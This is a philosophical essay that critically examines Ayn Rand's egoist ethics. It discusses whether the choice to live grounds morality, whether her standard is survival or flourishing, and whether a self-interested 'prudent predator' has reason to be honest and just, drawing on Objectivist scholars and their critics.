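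An Objectivist can also say that the passengers may stop the bomber. They have chosen to live, so they have reason to defend themselves, and Rand allows force against anyone who starts using it. But their right to defend themselves doesn't by itself give anyone grounds to condemn him, because people may also shoot a rabid dog that is about to attack them, and nobody thinks the dog is doing wrong.

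In a passage that Moen quotes, Wright says it is unacceptable to hold that such people have no moral obligations, "as if their nihilism were a moral dispensation." In a 2011 essay, he answered that by choosing death for no good reason, the bomber reveals "a real defect or corruption" in himself. Badhwar and Long reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if the choice expresses a corrupt character, then the choice is immoral, which the theory denied. Wright's defenders could say that a defect need not be immoral, since nobody blames the blind for their blindness, but a defect of that kind wouldn't make the bombing wrong either.

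Badhwar and Long consider another objection more important. The bombing is wrong because the bomber violates the passengers' rights and uses them as mere means to his own ends, and his decision to die as well doesn't remove those rights. Elsewhere in the entry they make the point with a smaller offence, stepping on someone's gouty toes out of spite. An egoist has to say that this is wrong because injustice and irrationality are bad for the person who does it. But stepping on the toes wouldn't be unjust or irrational if it cured the gout and he did it for that reason. The wrong therefore depends primarily on what he knows he is doing to the victim, which is why he should apologise to the victim and not to himself.

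This objection would stand even if Wright could prove that every needless suicide is a moral failure. The bomber would then be guilty of the same failure as a man who shoots himself alone in a field, and the wrong done to the passengers would still be unexplained. Rand's theory of rights is meant to protect the passengers, but the question is whether someone who has given up on his own life has any reason to respect their rights.

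### Can the choice be right or wrong?

Objectivists disagree about how to judge someone who rejects life. Leonard Peikoff, Rand's student and heir, wrote in his 1991 book on her philosophy that life is a value because we choose it, and that this choice comes before morality. But he also wrote that a man who threw away his life without cause "would belong on the lowest rung of hell", and that any human being would have to condemn him as a monster. He compared choosing to live with choosing to think, because he regarded both as a commitment to existence.

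Kelley, another Objectivist philosopher, thinks Peikoff's verdict sounds a lot like a moral evaluation, and adds that Objectivism has no room for intrinsic duties. Kelley seems right. Peikoff can condemn the bomber, as most people would want to, only by assuming a loyalty to existence that nobody chose. The words "without cause" also suggest that there are good and bad reasons for dying, and therefore some standard that applies before the choice to live.

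Kelley prefers to give up the condemnation. He argues that a value is something one acts to gain or keep, so when an animal stops resisting and waits for the predator to kill it, its life is no longer a value to it. The same goes for a person who doesn't care whether he lives or dies, and morality no longer applies to him. Kelley denies that this makes values subjective. People are free to choose life or not, but the facts allow only life to be an ultimate value, so someone who puts golf or chocolate éclairs in its place is making a mistake. Moen answers that the facts Kelley cites show only that other values presuppose life. Even if Kelley's argument worked, it would have the odd result that the devoted golfer is open to criticism while the man who cares about nothing is not, and values would be objective only for people who have chosen to live.

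The philosopher Tara Smith reaches a similar position in *Viable Values* (2000). She calls the choice to live "prerational" because the standards of rationality presuppose it, so the choice can be neither rational nor irrational. Yet, as Moen notes, she allows that suicide could be rational under certain conditions, and she writes that the choice depends on what kind of experience a person finds satisfactory. Smith could reply that these are reasons only for someone who has already chosen life and finds the life he chose out of reach. But if satisfying experience can count in favour of living, the choice seems open to reasons.

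Khawaja defends Smith by comparing the choice to live with the principle of non-contradiction, which states that a thing can't both be and not be at the same time and in the same respect. The principle applies only once someone has started thinking, so a person can escape it by not thinking. That doesn't threaten logic, because someone who doesn't think can't raise an objection. He argues that accepting the principle isn't arbitrary either, because a choice is arbitrary only if it ignores some principle that should have settled the matter, and no principle is more basic than this one. He believes the choice to live works in the same way, and that someone who rejects life becomes incapable of goal-directed action.

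The comparison fails because a man who no longer wants to live can still do great harm to other people, whereas a man who stops thinking does no harm to logic. The bomber can buy chemicals, test a detonator and read a bus timetable. O'Neil questions more generally whether moral laws are comparable to facts. He imagines a burglar who finds the arguments for natural law convincing but steals anyway. Nobody can defy gravity in that way, because a man who steps off a cliff falls whatever he believes.

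Allan Gotthelf, in an essay that Moen examines at length, argues that the choice to live is neither necessary nor optional. Nothing causes people to make it, and no moral rule requires it, because moral rules apply only once someone has chosen to live. But it differs from choosing between vanilla and chocolate ice cream, which is optional because either flavour serves a purpose the buyer already has. The choice to live serves no earlier purpose. Moen finds this sense of "optional" too narrow. If people can hold either life or something else as their ultimate goal, then they have an option in the ordinary sense.

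Gotthelf also suggests a better answer to the bomber. Someone who deliberates about whether to go on living hasn't left morality, because he has to weigh the question by values he already holds. Unless those values have become impossible to achieve, the answer is "yes, of course". A basic choice not to live is "simply a shutting down" rather than a decision. Gotthelf leaves open whether people shut down only after acting against their own lives for some time. If they do, nobody leaves morality without guilt.

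The bomber is still planning his timetable, so he hasn't shut down, and on this account morality still applies to him. But Gotthelf has to assume that anyone still weighing his options holds life as his ultimate value, and the bomber's ultimate value may be revenge. The account also gives the choice to live little role, because nobody can reject life by thinking it over, and a person who really has rejected it no longer does anything.

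Rasmussen avoids all this by denying that the value of life depends on a choice. Life is a value "because of what it is", he writes, and people have to choose it only to do what they ought to do anyway. If he is right, the bomber can't opt out of what Rasmussen calls the "moral game". His reading gives Rand's ethics the strongest claim to objectivity, but it is hard to reconcile with her statement that every "must" is conditional, and Gotthelf rejects it as an interpretation of her. Kelley thinks that an appeal to man's natural function has the argument backwards, because using the capacities to think, eat and produce to survive is valuable only if a person's survival already has some value for him. Rasmussen also accepts that dying can sometimes be better, when a person has no chance of a life proper to a human being, so on his view the end that nature sets can't simply be staying alive.

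### Does anyone actually make this choice?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Badhwar and Long doubt that people choose to live often enough for that choice to support a morality. They argue that most people live by default, because nature gives us desires for food, water, pleasure and security, and with them an implicit desire to stay alive. Feral children, for example, have survived for years among wild animals. Adults seriously ask whether they want to live only when living takes effort, as in a grave illness or a deep depression. And children learn not to hit others or grab their things long before the question occurs to them.

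The usual reply is that people make the choice implicitly whenever they act. One version is Den Uyl and Rasmussen's argument from choice, which holds that anyone who values anything must also value the life that makes valuing possible. But O'Neil points out that this argument ignores time. A man making a decision at noon is already alive then and can't choose otherwise. He can only decide whether to be alive later, and he doesn't need to value his life tomorrow in order to value something now. He can consistently want to live for another hour or another year and no longer. If he wants a lunch of poisonous mushrooms more than he wants a long life, eating them is not illogical. Den Uyl and Rasmussen maintain that death can't be an ultimate value because it needs no action to maintain it. O'Neil agrees that staying dead takes no effort, but answers that dying at a chosen time may take considerable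 ingenuity and courage.

So appealing to an implicit choice to live doesn't help much against the bomber. His preparations show that he wants to stay alive until he gets on the bus, which he manages to do.

Another possibility is to base morality on the desires that keep most people alive instead of on a choice to live. Moen does something like this when he says that he acknowledges it as a fact that happiness is better for him than suffering, rather than choosing to regard it that way. Given the kind of being he is, he says, he can't do otherwise. The choice to live can then be right or wrong, since it is rational for someone who has reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness, and irrational for someone who has reason to expect the opposite. Even the bomber can't opt out of morality if he can feel the difference between happiness and suffering.

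Moen's proposal makes the choice to live much less arbitrary, and it explains why pointing to friends, music or a better treatment may persuade a desperate person to go on. But on this view, a man who really can expect more misery than happiness is right to want to die, and his own happiness is still the only thing that could give him a reason not to kill a busload of strangers along with himself.

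## Is the standard staying alive or living well?

Choosing to live could mean choosing only not to die, or choosing a certain kind of life. Rand's lecture *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961) doesn't settle which she meant, because it names three different ends. For organisms in general, the end is survival. For human beings, the standard is "man's survival qua man", which means survival *as* a human being. Later she calls the achievement of one's own happiness "man's highest moral purpose".

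Rand thought that maintaining life and pursuing happiness "are not two separate issues", because pursuing rational goals both keeps a person alive and makes him happy. That may be true of most lives, but a foundation for ethics also has to determine which end counts when a person can achieve only one.

Suppose a botanist falls ill at forty. If she takes a drug every day, she will live to eighty and still think clearly, work hard and deal honestly with people, but the drug will make her miserable and she will enjoy none of it. If she refuses the drug, she will enjoy her plants and friends but die at seventy.

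Rand distinguishes a standard from a purpose. Man's life is the standard for everybody, while the botanist's purpose is her own life. This does not settle the question, because the distinction fits two quite different views, as Long (2000) points out in *Reason and Value*. The standard could be generalisations about how human beings stay alive, which people follow because working out every case afresh would be too difficult. Or it could be an ideal of a truly human life, which the botanist's own life has to live up to. The survival rules would require her to take the drug, but the ideal might not.

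### Survival

Kelley, Gotthelf and Smith take the end to be literal survival, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and regard both morality and happiness as means to it. Their best text is Rand's statement that the standard for any organism is its life, "or: that which is required for the organism's survival". Her indestructible robot also supports them. Long notes that an immortal being could still succeed or fail at living the kind of life that suits its nature, so if Rand thought it could have no values, she seems to have had bare survival in mind. (He adds that her robot can't be changed in any way, which muddies the example.)

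Survivalists accept that people should live full and happy lives. Saint-André (1993), in *A Philosophy for Living on Earth*, reports that Kelley thinks flourishing is the ideal way to live, and that the dispute is only about what justifies it. Kelley argues that every part of a good life must somehow improve a person's prospects of staying alive, because only "the alternative of existence or non-existence" can keep judgments of value from being arbitrary. He says this includes friendship, self-esteem and the enjoyment of art, because human beings survive by reasoning and these needs arise from the nature of reason.

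Saint-André wonders whether people without friends or art would die sooner. He suggests that if length of life is what matters, philosophers should find out what the longest-lived people value. Friendship might well pass this test, since lonely people tend to die younger, but the test seems unlikely to favour Howard Roark's embattled career as an architect over a quiet job in an insurance office. Saint-André also says that life expectancy in communist Eastern Europe wasn't significantly lower than in the West. He probably understates the gap, which had reached several years by the 1980s, but millions of people grew old under a system that Rand considered hostile to human life.

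On the survivalist reading, the botanist should take the drug. Badhwar and Long object in the encyclopedia that this reading makes a long, unhappy life better than a somewhat shorter happy one, and "just as good as a long and happy one". This objection is powerful, even though it comes from a long list by two writers who favour the flourishing reading.

A survivalist can reply that misery is dangerous. Moen quotes a later essay in which Rand says that a chronic lack of pleasure gradually drains a man's vitality until "his inner motor stops" and he no longer wants to go on. This explains why a survivalist should usually care about happiness. But the botanist won't lose the will to live until she is eighty. Moen argues that if happiness matters only because it keeps people alive, there is nothing wrong with her life as long as she can endure it.

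Survival is attractive as a foundation for ethics because anyone can tell whether a person is alive, and nearly everyone wants to be, but it supports little of Rand's morality. Staying alive clearly requires people to eat properly, and perhaps to keep the peace with neighbours who could kill them. Badhwar and Long point out that humans would have died out long ago if survival required Rand's virtues.

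### A rational life as the end

Rand says that reason, purpose and self-esteem are "the means to and the realization of one's ultimate value". By calling them the realization of the ultimate value, she suggests that they are part of it. If they were only a means, a person could in principle replace them with something else that worked as well. Badhwar and Long add that Rand doesn't describe the relation between these values and the virtues as one of means to end. The virtue of rationality, for instance, consists in accepting reason as one's only guide, which is the same as valuing reason. On this reading, a good life consists of living rationally, rather than being a result of it.

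Long goes through Rand's explanation of "survival qua man" phrase by phrase and finds that she never settles whether the standard is staying alive or living well. She says that it doesn't mean "a momentary or a merely physical survival". "Merely physical" suggests that the quality of a life matters, but she goes on to complain that the survival of a man who accepts any terms "may or may not last a week or a year", which is about quantity. She compares an immoral life to a diseased body, as if it were bad in itself, and then calls it "a brief span of agony". Long asks whether, for Rand, anything is wrong with such a life apart from its being short. The words "qua man" could limit the means, because human beings can't survive as cattle do, or they could limit the end, so that some ways of staying alive for eighty years don't count as human survival.

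The main difficulty for this reading is that Rand often denied that virtue is an end in itself. In *Atlas Shrugged* she wrote that life is the reward of virtue, and happiness "the goal and reward of life". But if living rationally is the goal, virtue is its own reward and happiness is an extra.

This reading also shares survivalism's problem with the botanist, because it implies that she should take the drug. She would be equally rational, productive and honest either way, and the drug would give her ten more years of such a life. A defender might answer that a life without joy isn't fully rational, but that would make joy part of the end too, as the flourishing reading does.

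Making a rational life the end has a clear benefit, because honesty and productive work no longer have to lengthen anyone's life to be worthwhile. But the argument from life and death then no longer explains why this end is the right one, and a monk could say just as confidently that the realization of his life is prayer.

### Flourishing

Badhwar, Long and Mack think that Rand's writings contain more than one view, and that the best of them makes flourishing the end. Den Uyl and Rasmussen think she meant flourishing all along. By flourishing, they all mean something like Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, a life in which a person finds fulfilment in activities that are really worth doing. Kelley, in a review that Bidinotto quotes, calls Den Uyl and Rasmussen's version "an Aristotelian amendment to the Objectivist ethics", because they make reasoned choice part of the end as well as a means to it.

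The best evidence that Rand's standard is living well is in her novels. When the government captures John Galt and an official asks whether he wants to live, Galt answers that he wants it "so passionately that I will accept no substitute". Evidently he would count merely staying alive as a substitute. He also says that he would kill himself rather than let his captors torture Dagny Taggart. In her essay "The Ethics of Emergencies", Rand allows a man to give his life for the woman he loves, because life without her could be unbearable. Long remarks that if survival were the standard, such a man would be making a serious mistake and should get psychotherapy to bring his feelings into line with his interests. The man's choice fits better with Aristotle's view that a decent person prefers "a year of fine living to many years of living at random".

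In *The Winnowing of Ayn Rand* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Long adds that Roark and Dagny refrain from cheating their customers because they would despise themselves for living off other people, not because they hope honesty will help them live longer. They care about what they can live with, meaning what they can do and still respect themselves.

Rand's heroes do think this way, but that doesn't show what makes honesty right. A woman may run every morning because she loves running, even though it is good for her because it keeps her heart healthy. A survivalist can say that Roark's pride works the same way, and that Roark values honesty for itself even though human survival is what justifies it. Galt's threat is harder to explain this way, because his death would end the life that is supposed to justify his values.

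If flourishing is the end, the botanist should refuse the drug, or at least may refuse it, and most people would agree. But the theory provides no way to weigh years of life against joy. If the drug gave her forty extra years instead of ten, or made her only a little gloomy, she would have to use her own judgment to decide whether to take it.

Long accepts that she would, and that people have to use judgment to identify flourishing. He argues that flourishing should be the end because it fits our other moral beliefs better than bare survival does. On his Aristotelian view of knowledge, beliefs support one another, so a belief about value can count as evidence about human nature. He also treats desires and emotions as evidence until something else we know conflicts with them. Rand insisted that emotions "are not tools of cognition" and called people guided by them whim-worshippers. Long cheerfully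 admits that Aristotelianism is "a cult of whim-worship" by this definition.

He also points out that most of Rand's admirers came to her through *The Fountainhead* or *Atlas Shrugged*, and loved the heroes before they had read any of the arguments. This is ironic, since her official theory bases ethics on argument. But other readers have found Tolstoy's peasants or the lives of the saints just as inspiring, and Long's method equally allows them to start from those.

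### Does "life" change its meaning?

In *Survival Flourishing Intuition* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Huemer says that Rand probably had no settled position on whether the standard is survival or flourishing, and thought different things at different times. He finds flourishing much more plausible as an ethical standard, and doubts that *Atlas Shrugged* would have impressed him if its heroes had been centenarians studying actuarial tables. But he thinks survival connects more clearly to the foundations Rand was trying to lay. He asks whether he could test the claim that never starting the use of force is part of flourishing ("Is there an empirical test I can perform?") or would just have to rely on intuition.

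Moen quotes Huemer's earlier critique of Rand's lecture, in which Huemer calls "qua man" a "fudge word" because it can mean whatever is convenient at the time. The complaint is that "life" changes its meaning partway through the argument. At the start it has to mean not being dead, because Rand derives value from the fact that every organism faces the alternative of life or death. By the end it means a life of reason, productive work and pride, and the importance of living that way doesn't follow from the importance of staying alive.

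Moen makes the shift easier to see. In one sense, a man obviously has to live as a man, since he would soon die if he tried to live as a snail or a bed bug. But Rand also wants to say that some of the lives people can live are better than others. Calling these better lives "proper to a rational being" doesn't help, because in her theory words like "proper" get their meaning from "value", and "value" gets its meaning from "life". If life means staying alive, then a proper life is one that keeps a person alive.

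Saint-André seeks a position between the two meanings. He notes that for Rand a code of values is used to grade actions by how far they achieve its standard, so the answers can be matters of degree. Nobody dies for lack of art, he says, but art helps people to know themselves and enjoy living, so a life with art is "more fully human" than a life without it. Many people would agree, but someone content without art could ask how to measure how human a life is. Saint-André therefore leaves Huemer's question unanswered, because it applies equally to the phrase "more fully human".

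Rand's defenders face a general trade-off in defining the ultimate end. The less they include in it, the easier it is to show from the facts that people have that end, but the less morality follows from it. If they include reason, honesty and joy, plenty of morality follows, but only because they built it into the end.

### Life as the standard, happiness as the purpose

Moen tries to avoid this choice by drawing on another of Rand's remarks, that happiness "can properly be the purpose of ethics, but not the standard". He suggests that happiness makes life worth living, but that people should aim at life in order to be happy. Similarly, an archer aims above the bull's eye to hit it, and a jogger who runs for her health does better to think about reaching the top of the hill than about her health.

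On this view, people shouldn't aim directly at happiness, because what makes them happy depends on what they already value. Moen points out that the 2012 American presidential election delighted Barack Obama's supporters and upset Mitt Romney's. He also imagines a man who grew up believing that homosexuality is disgraceful and whose best friend comes out to him as gay. Following his feelings would end a good friendship, but if he stayed calm and thought again, he might keep the friend and find that his feelings gradually changed. Following the advice "do whatever makes you happy" would lead him to act on a prejudice, so he needs a standard outside his feelings. Moen proposes the man's own life as that standard.

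This theory is attractive. It makes sense of Rand's remark and gives the botanist a reasonable answer. In one of Moen's own cases, a patient with two years to live can buy two or three more months with a medicine that costs three quarters of his salary and makes him constantly nauseous. Moen thinks the patient should refuse it if the poverty and nausea are bad enough.

But in that case Moen departs from the supposed standard. When life and happiness conflict, Moen puts happiness first, so life is only a rule of thumb. Moen admits that it is a psychological question whether aiming at life is the best way to become happy, and the answer may differ from person to person. Some people are happiest when they forget about their own lives and look after their children or a church.

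It is also doubtful that Rand held this view, though Moen says only that she might have. She describes a person's own life as "that ultimate value, that end in itself", and where she defines "standard" and "purpose", she gives the purpose as a life proper to a rational being. She does call pure happiness an end in itself, but she adds that a person who experiences it is greeting the fact that *life* is an end in itself.

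Moen's theory has a firm starting point, since almost everyone knows from experience that happiness is better than misery. How much morality he can derive from this depends on what makes people happy. That is a question for psychologists, and Rand would have disliked leaving it to them.

### Rand and Aristotle on work

The most developed recent defence of the survival reading is Gregory Salmieri's *"Man's Life" as the Standard of Value* (2026), a chapter in *Two Philosophers: Aristotle and Ayn Rand*. Salmieri argues that Aristotle and Rand both judge actions by a specifically human form of life, which for both is a life of reason. They disagree about what reason is for. Aristotle thought that it reaches its height in a philosopher contemplating eternal truths, and after that in a statesman. He considered work for a living at best a distraction and often degrading, so other people, including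 slaves, had to do it for those who lived well. Rand defined production as "the application of reason to the problem of survival", and admired inventors and industrialists above all.

According to Salmieri, Rand's early view was closer to Aristotle's than her later one. Kira, the heroine of *We the Living* (1936), thinks she is alive because she knows what she wants, not because she eats and breathes. She wants to build aluminium bridges and gives no thought to who needs them. In *Atlas Shrugged*, by contrast, Eddie Willers, who works for Dagny's railway, at first separates "the best within us" from business and earning a living, but at the end realises that they are the same.

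Salmieri questions whether virtue must be either a means to life or a part of it. People cook to eat, but they also eat to have the energy to cook and do everything else. A life is a whole made of activities that keep one another going, and reasoning both sustains a human life and makes up a large part of it. People also don't all have to live the same life. Salmieri compares a person to a poet writing a sonnet for a wedding. The form and the couple restrict what the poet can write, but he still has to invent the poem, and a completely different sonnet might have been just as good.

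Salmieri's main argument against Aristotelian ethics is that it gives no way to tell human nature from local custom. Aristotle took the habits of Greek gentlemen for the human form of life, and so had no ground for rejecting slavery. Rand's standard is meant to prevent such mistakes by counting a trait as a virtue only if it contributes to the process by which human beings survive, and as a vice only if it drains or distracts from that process. Salmieri adds that a vice need not make an early death probable, since organisms can live a long time with something wrong with them.

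That addition protects the theory from the counterexample of immoral people who live long, contented lives, but it also makes the theory much harder to test. Doctors can say that a damaged kidney is bad for a patient even if he dies of something else, because kidney damage raises the risk of death across many patients. Salmieri would need similar evidence about vices, and his own example shows how easily people can go wrong without it. Rand condemned both homosexuality and promiscuity as immoral. He thinks she was right about promiscuity and wrong about homosexuality, but says that such questions need research in psychology. The standard didn't stop Rand from mistaking a prejudice for a fact of nature, although her successors can use it to identify what kind of evidence would correct her.

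Salmieri's richer idea of survival does not settle the botanist's case either. Her misery counts against the drug if it weakens her ability to sustain herself, but on the drug she sustains herself for forty years. He could say that both of her possible lives meet the standard and leave the choice to her. That seems humane, but she would then have to choose on some basis other than survival.

### Foot's natural goodness

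The British philosopher Philippa Foot, who did not draw on Rand, gives some support to the flourishing reading. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argues that moral virtues and vices resemble the features that make other living things good or defective members of their species. An owl that can't see in the dark is defective regardless of how anyone feels about it, and something is similarly wrong with a human being who can't keep a promise. If Foot is right, living well as a human being has a factual basis even though it means more than staying alive.

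But her standard is how a species lives, and an individual can do well by falling short of it. One of her examples is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join in the hunt. By her standard the wolf is defective, although it may be fat and safe. This is awkward for anyone who wants to base egoism on flourishing, since it suggests that a standard based on human nature requires people to do their share even when they would gain by not doing it.

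Foot also may not be able to get the virtues she wants from biology. Salmieri notes that Parisa Moosavi (2019) worries that violence and deception might turn out to be virtues if morality rested on biological functions, since they have served many animals well. Moosavi suggests treating the human form of life as something we can't describe without making value judgments. That would keep violence from counting as a virtue, but then nobody could claim to have found the virtues by studying biology.

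## Why should a self-interested person be honest and just?

Foot's wolf eats with the pack without joining the hunt, and does well for itself. Rand has to show that a human being who lived like that would do badly, because in her ethics his own good is his only reason to be honest or just. She argues that honesty and justice are forms of rationality, and that anyone who gives them up damages reason, the faculty he depends on to live.

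She names seven virtues:

- Rationality is accepting reason as one's only source of knowledge and only guide to action.
- Productiveness is supporting one's life by work that makes the fullest use of one's mind.
- Pride is moral ambition, the effort to build a character worth having.
- Independence is forming one's own judgments and living by the work of one's own mind.
- Integrity is never sacrificing one's convictions to other people's opinions or wishes.
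- Honesty is never trying to fake reality.
- Justice is never seeking or granting what someone hasn't earned or doesn't deserve.

Rand's list of virtues doesn't include kindness or generosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she denied that charity was a major virtue, although her heroes are often strikingly kind. In *The Fountainhead*, Roark goes out of his way to give hope to a young sculptor who is close to collapse.

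In her Wisconsin lecture, Rand treats independence, integrity, honesty and justice as parts of what rationality means, and gives each about a clause. Neera Badhwar fills in some of the steps in *Yes, We Can Get Along* (Cato Unbound, 2010). On this argument, human beings survive by reasoning, so they must reason well and preserve their ability to do so. To reason well and live accordingly is to be virtuous. Badhwar doesn't think these premises strongly support the conclusion, because a prudent free-rider can apparently reason well and still live off other people.

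Tara Smith defends all seven virtues at length in *Ayn Rand's Normative Ethics* (2006). She explains independence by imagining someone alone on a desert island, who has to work out for herself how to stay alive. If other people arrive and offer advice, the castaway still has to judge whether it is good. This is persuasive, and the same example supports rationality and productiveness. But a castaway who is alone has nobody to cheat, so Rand needs a further argument for honesty and justice towards other people.

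### Faking reality

Rand thinks honesty is first of all a relation to the facts, whereas most people think of it as something they owe to others. She calls it "only another name for rationality" in notes quoted in Smith's chapter on honesty. Pretending that a roof is sound doesn't keep the rain out. Craig Biddle's *The Virtue of Honesty* (2013), a chapter section republished by The Objective Standard, describes honesty as the flip side of rationality, because a person who is committed to acting on the facts must also be committed not to do otherwise.

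It is fairly clear why nobody should lie to himself about the condition of his roof. But a swindler can deceive others without deceiving himself. He may know that the shares he sells are worthless, and he makes money because his customers don't know it.

Rand argues that a person who deceives others harms himself by becoming dependent on them. In Galt's speech, excerpted under *Honesty* in the Ayn Rand Lexicon, the deceiver becomes "a pawn of their blindness" and has to dread and flee their intelligence. A swindler has to avoid the well-informed customers an honest dealer can welcome, along with most of the people worth knowing. Rand adds that success makes a scientist more confident and a con man more panicky. Smith similarly argues that a liar who thinks of himself as a puppeteer has to live up to other people's picture of him, and so bases his actions on that picture instead of on the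 facts.

That is a good description of someone who lives by fraud, but it fits a single lie less well. It also exaggerates the difference between liars and everyone else. Other people's beliefs are facts too, and even an honest shopkeeper has to pay attention to his reputation.

Peikoff argues in *Honesty as the Rejection of Unreality*, an excerpt from his book on Rand's philosophy, that nobody can contain even a single lie, because all facts are interconnected and one act of faking leads to another. A man who invents a university degree to get a job may also have to invent a thesis, change the dates of an earlier job and avoid graduates of the same year. Peikoff says that reality eventually becomes "a time bomb waiting to explode in his face."

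Some lies grow like this, but most connections between facts never come up in conversation. If a driver falsely tells a policeman that she didn't see the sign, probably nobody will mention the sign again. Badhwar and Long point out in the encyclopedia that people can also forget an evasion, or accept it in themselves, without further evasions to support it.

Smith's exceptions raise another difficulty. She allows people to mislead someone who is using force against them, but not to tell white lies to spare someone's feelings. A householder may therefore tell an armed burglar that there is no safe. But elsewhere in the chapter, in a line quoted in The Objective Standard's *Six Clarifying Quotes on Honesty*, Smith says flatly that "faking reality is futile." The householder's lie doesn't change the fact that there is a safe, but it can still save the money inside. If deception can do that,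 it can presumably also help a swindler take someone else's money.

An Objectivist can answer that the householder is keeping her own money, while the swindler is taking someone else's. That seems the right distinction. But it depends on who is entitled to the money, so the argument against swindling now relies on justice rather than on the fact that pretending something is true doesn't make it true.

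Even honesty with oneself may have exceptions. *Falling Short of Perfection*, The Atlas Society's review of Smith's book, criticizes her for ignoring the research on "positive illusions", which suggests that some self-deception is necessary for a healthy mind. Psychologists dispute this, but if it is true, the castaway might do better if she slightly overestimated her chances.

### Judging people and dealing fairly with them

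Rand's case for justice also begins from facts. Under *Justice* in the Ayn Rand Lexicon, Galt says that people can't fake one another's characters any more than they can fake nature. Nobody pays as much for rusty scrap as for shining metal, and likewise nobody should value a scoundrel above a hero. Smith argues that because other people can help or harm one's values in countless ways, a selfish person has every reason to evaluate them objectively "and to treat them accordingly."

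It is hard to dispute that a self-interested person should judge character accurately, since a lender who mistakes a reckless borrower for a careful one will lose money. But treating people "accordingly" can mean either treating them in whatever way their characters make profitable or giving them what they deserve. A swindler who picks a widow because he has correctly judged her to be honest, trusting and rich is treating her accordingly in the first sense but not the second.

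Rand's model of justice is the trader, who exchanges value for value and doesn't take what he hasn't earned. Trade usually benefits both sides, and a reputation for fairness brings more of it, so an egoist has good reason to deal fairly with people he will meet again or who talk to each other. That includes most of the people most of us deal with, but not all of them.

### Principles or calculation?

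Rand would probably say that these doubts come from looking at choices one at a time. She says that an animal lives through separate cycles of breeding or storing food, but a human life is a continuous whole, and a person has to choose his goals "in the context and terms of a lifetime." As Binswanger told Nozick, nobody can foresee how a whole life will go, so people need principles, by which Rand means general truths that cover many particular cases. In the Ayn Rand Lexicon's entry on principles, she compares the supposedly practical man who does without them to someone who sets out from New York to Los Angeles without a map, chooses his turns by his mood and the weather, and never arrives.

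This has a lot of merit, especially since people judge the odds poorly when they badly want something. A gambler who decides each evening whether one small bet would hurt will probably lose more than a gambler who never bets.

Rand's example compares driving with a map to driving at random, but a clever thief also follows a general policy. He works hard, pays his debts, keeps his promises, and steals only when the gain is large and the risk is tiny, and he can do this for a lifetime. Rand needs to show that this policy is worse for him than never stealing. She can't just call it the wrong kind of policy because, as Smith says, on Rand's view the authority of principles "stems entirely from their egoistic practicality." If careful stealing is more practical, Rand has no other grounds for telling him to be honest.

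### The prudent predator

Philosophers call this thief the prudent predator. He wrongs others only when he expects to gain and is unlikely to be caught, unlike the brutes Rand describes, who grab what they can until a stronger brute kills them. Rand is right that if everybody lived by looting, there would soon be nothing to loot. In *Omitting Practical Wisdom* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Badhwar considers it beyond doubt that people can't expect to live long unless most of those around them behave fairly well, and that predators survive only as free-riders. But the prudent predator intends to free-ride. A society of producers can support a few people like him, and Rand herself says that looters survive thanks to their victims.

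Suppose a bookkeeper notices that a customer has paid a $10,000 invoice twice. She can move the second payment into her own account. She thinks there is a 2 percent chance that someone will find out, in which case she will have to return the money and will also lose her job, her good name and perhaps her freedom. She would pay $200,000 to avoid all that. (The dollars can stand for anything she cares about.) If G is the gain, p the chance of discovery and L the loss, then

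expected gain = (1 − p) × G − p × L

which in her case is 0.98 × $10,000 − 0.02 × $200,000, or $9,800 − $4,000. On average, the theft makes her $5,800 better off. With these stakes it pays as long as the chance of discovery is below G ÷ (G + L), or about 4.8 percent.

Objectivists who accept these odds can reverse the result only by adding a loss of more than $5,800 that she would suffer even if nobody ever found out, since the $200,000 already covers everything that happens if somebody does. This loss would have to grow with the overpayment. If the customer had overpaid by $100,000, her expected gain would be $94,000, and the loss would have to be greater than that.

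### Three replies

The simplest reply, which is good but limited, is that she has misjudged the risk. If the real chance of discovery is 5 percent instead of 2, the theft loses her $500 on average. Stealing regularly is also riskier than it looks, since someone who runs a 2 percent risk each time has slightly less than an even chance of completing thirty-five thefts undiscovered. If one discovery would also expose all her earlier thefts and force her to repay them, each new theft puts more at stake, and the expected gain from the thirtieth is zero.

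So a prudent predator should steal only rarely, but some thefts are still in her interest. Keeping a $100,000 overpayment is in her interest if the risk of getting caught is below one in three. If she estimates that risk at 2 percent, she would have to be a very poor judge for it to actually be one in three.

Objectivists can also reply that character is indivisible. Rand says that a rational person must never "seek to get away with contradictions", and since all the virtues she names are aspects of rationality, nobody can give up one and keep the rest intact. On this view, the bookkeeper can't steal once and otherwise remain the same person. She will have to dodge the auditor's questions and avoid thinking about what she has done, and that habit will spread to the rest of her thinking.

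But it isn't obvious what contradiction she is trying to get away with. She can admit to herself that she is a thief, that stealing is usually foolish, and that this theft is an exception. Whether the damage spreads anyway is a psychological question, like how much guilt she will feel. Badhwar and Long answer that people and societies vary so much that claims about the rewards of virtue and the harms of vice hold only "for the most part". Other people often forgive an occasional wrong, and a small injustice sometimes brings a large reward. Doing the right thing can also cause psychological harm, which may be greater than the harm from doing wrong. Badhwar and Long mention Henry Cameron, an architect in *The Fountainhead*, whom Rand herself portrays as embittered.

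The boldest reply is that the bookkeeper hasn't gained anything. According to Galt, "neither love nor fame nor cash is a value if obtained by fraud". He has a point about love. A man who wins a woman's love by pretending to be someone else hasn't got what he wanted, because the person she loves doesn't exist. Fame may be similar, at least for a plagiarist who wants people to admire his talent. The claim is weakest for cash, since a stolen $10,000 buys the same dental work as $10,000 earned honestly.

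The Objectivist may insist that the money still isn't a value for her, because a life proper to a human being is one in which people earn what they have. This reply is open to a criticism by Eric Mack, a philosopher who admires Rand's individualism. In "Problematic Arguments in Randian Ethics" (2003), Mack examines claims that "man's survival requires" some kind of conduct, such as being rational or productive. He accuses Rand and her followers of illicitly shifting back and forth between two ways of understanding and defending such claims, a set of moves he calls "the Shuffle".

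The claim that "man's survival requires honesty" can be read causally or conceptually. On the causal reading, it means that dishonest people tend to die early or fare badly. That gives a bookkeeper who is tempted to steal a reason to be honest, but it needs evidence and allows exceptions, and she may think she has found one. On the conceptual reading, it means that a dishonest life doesn't count as the survival of man *qua* man. This allows no exceptions, but it tells her only that Objectivists wouldn't describe her life that way, which she may not mind. The claim seems to give everyone a reason never to steal only if it combines the force of the causal reading with the strictness of the conceptual one.

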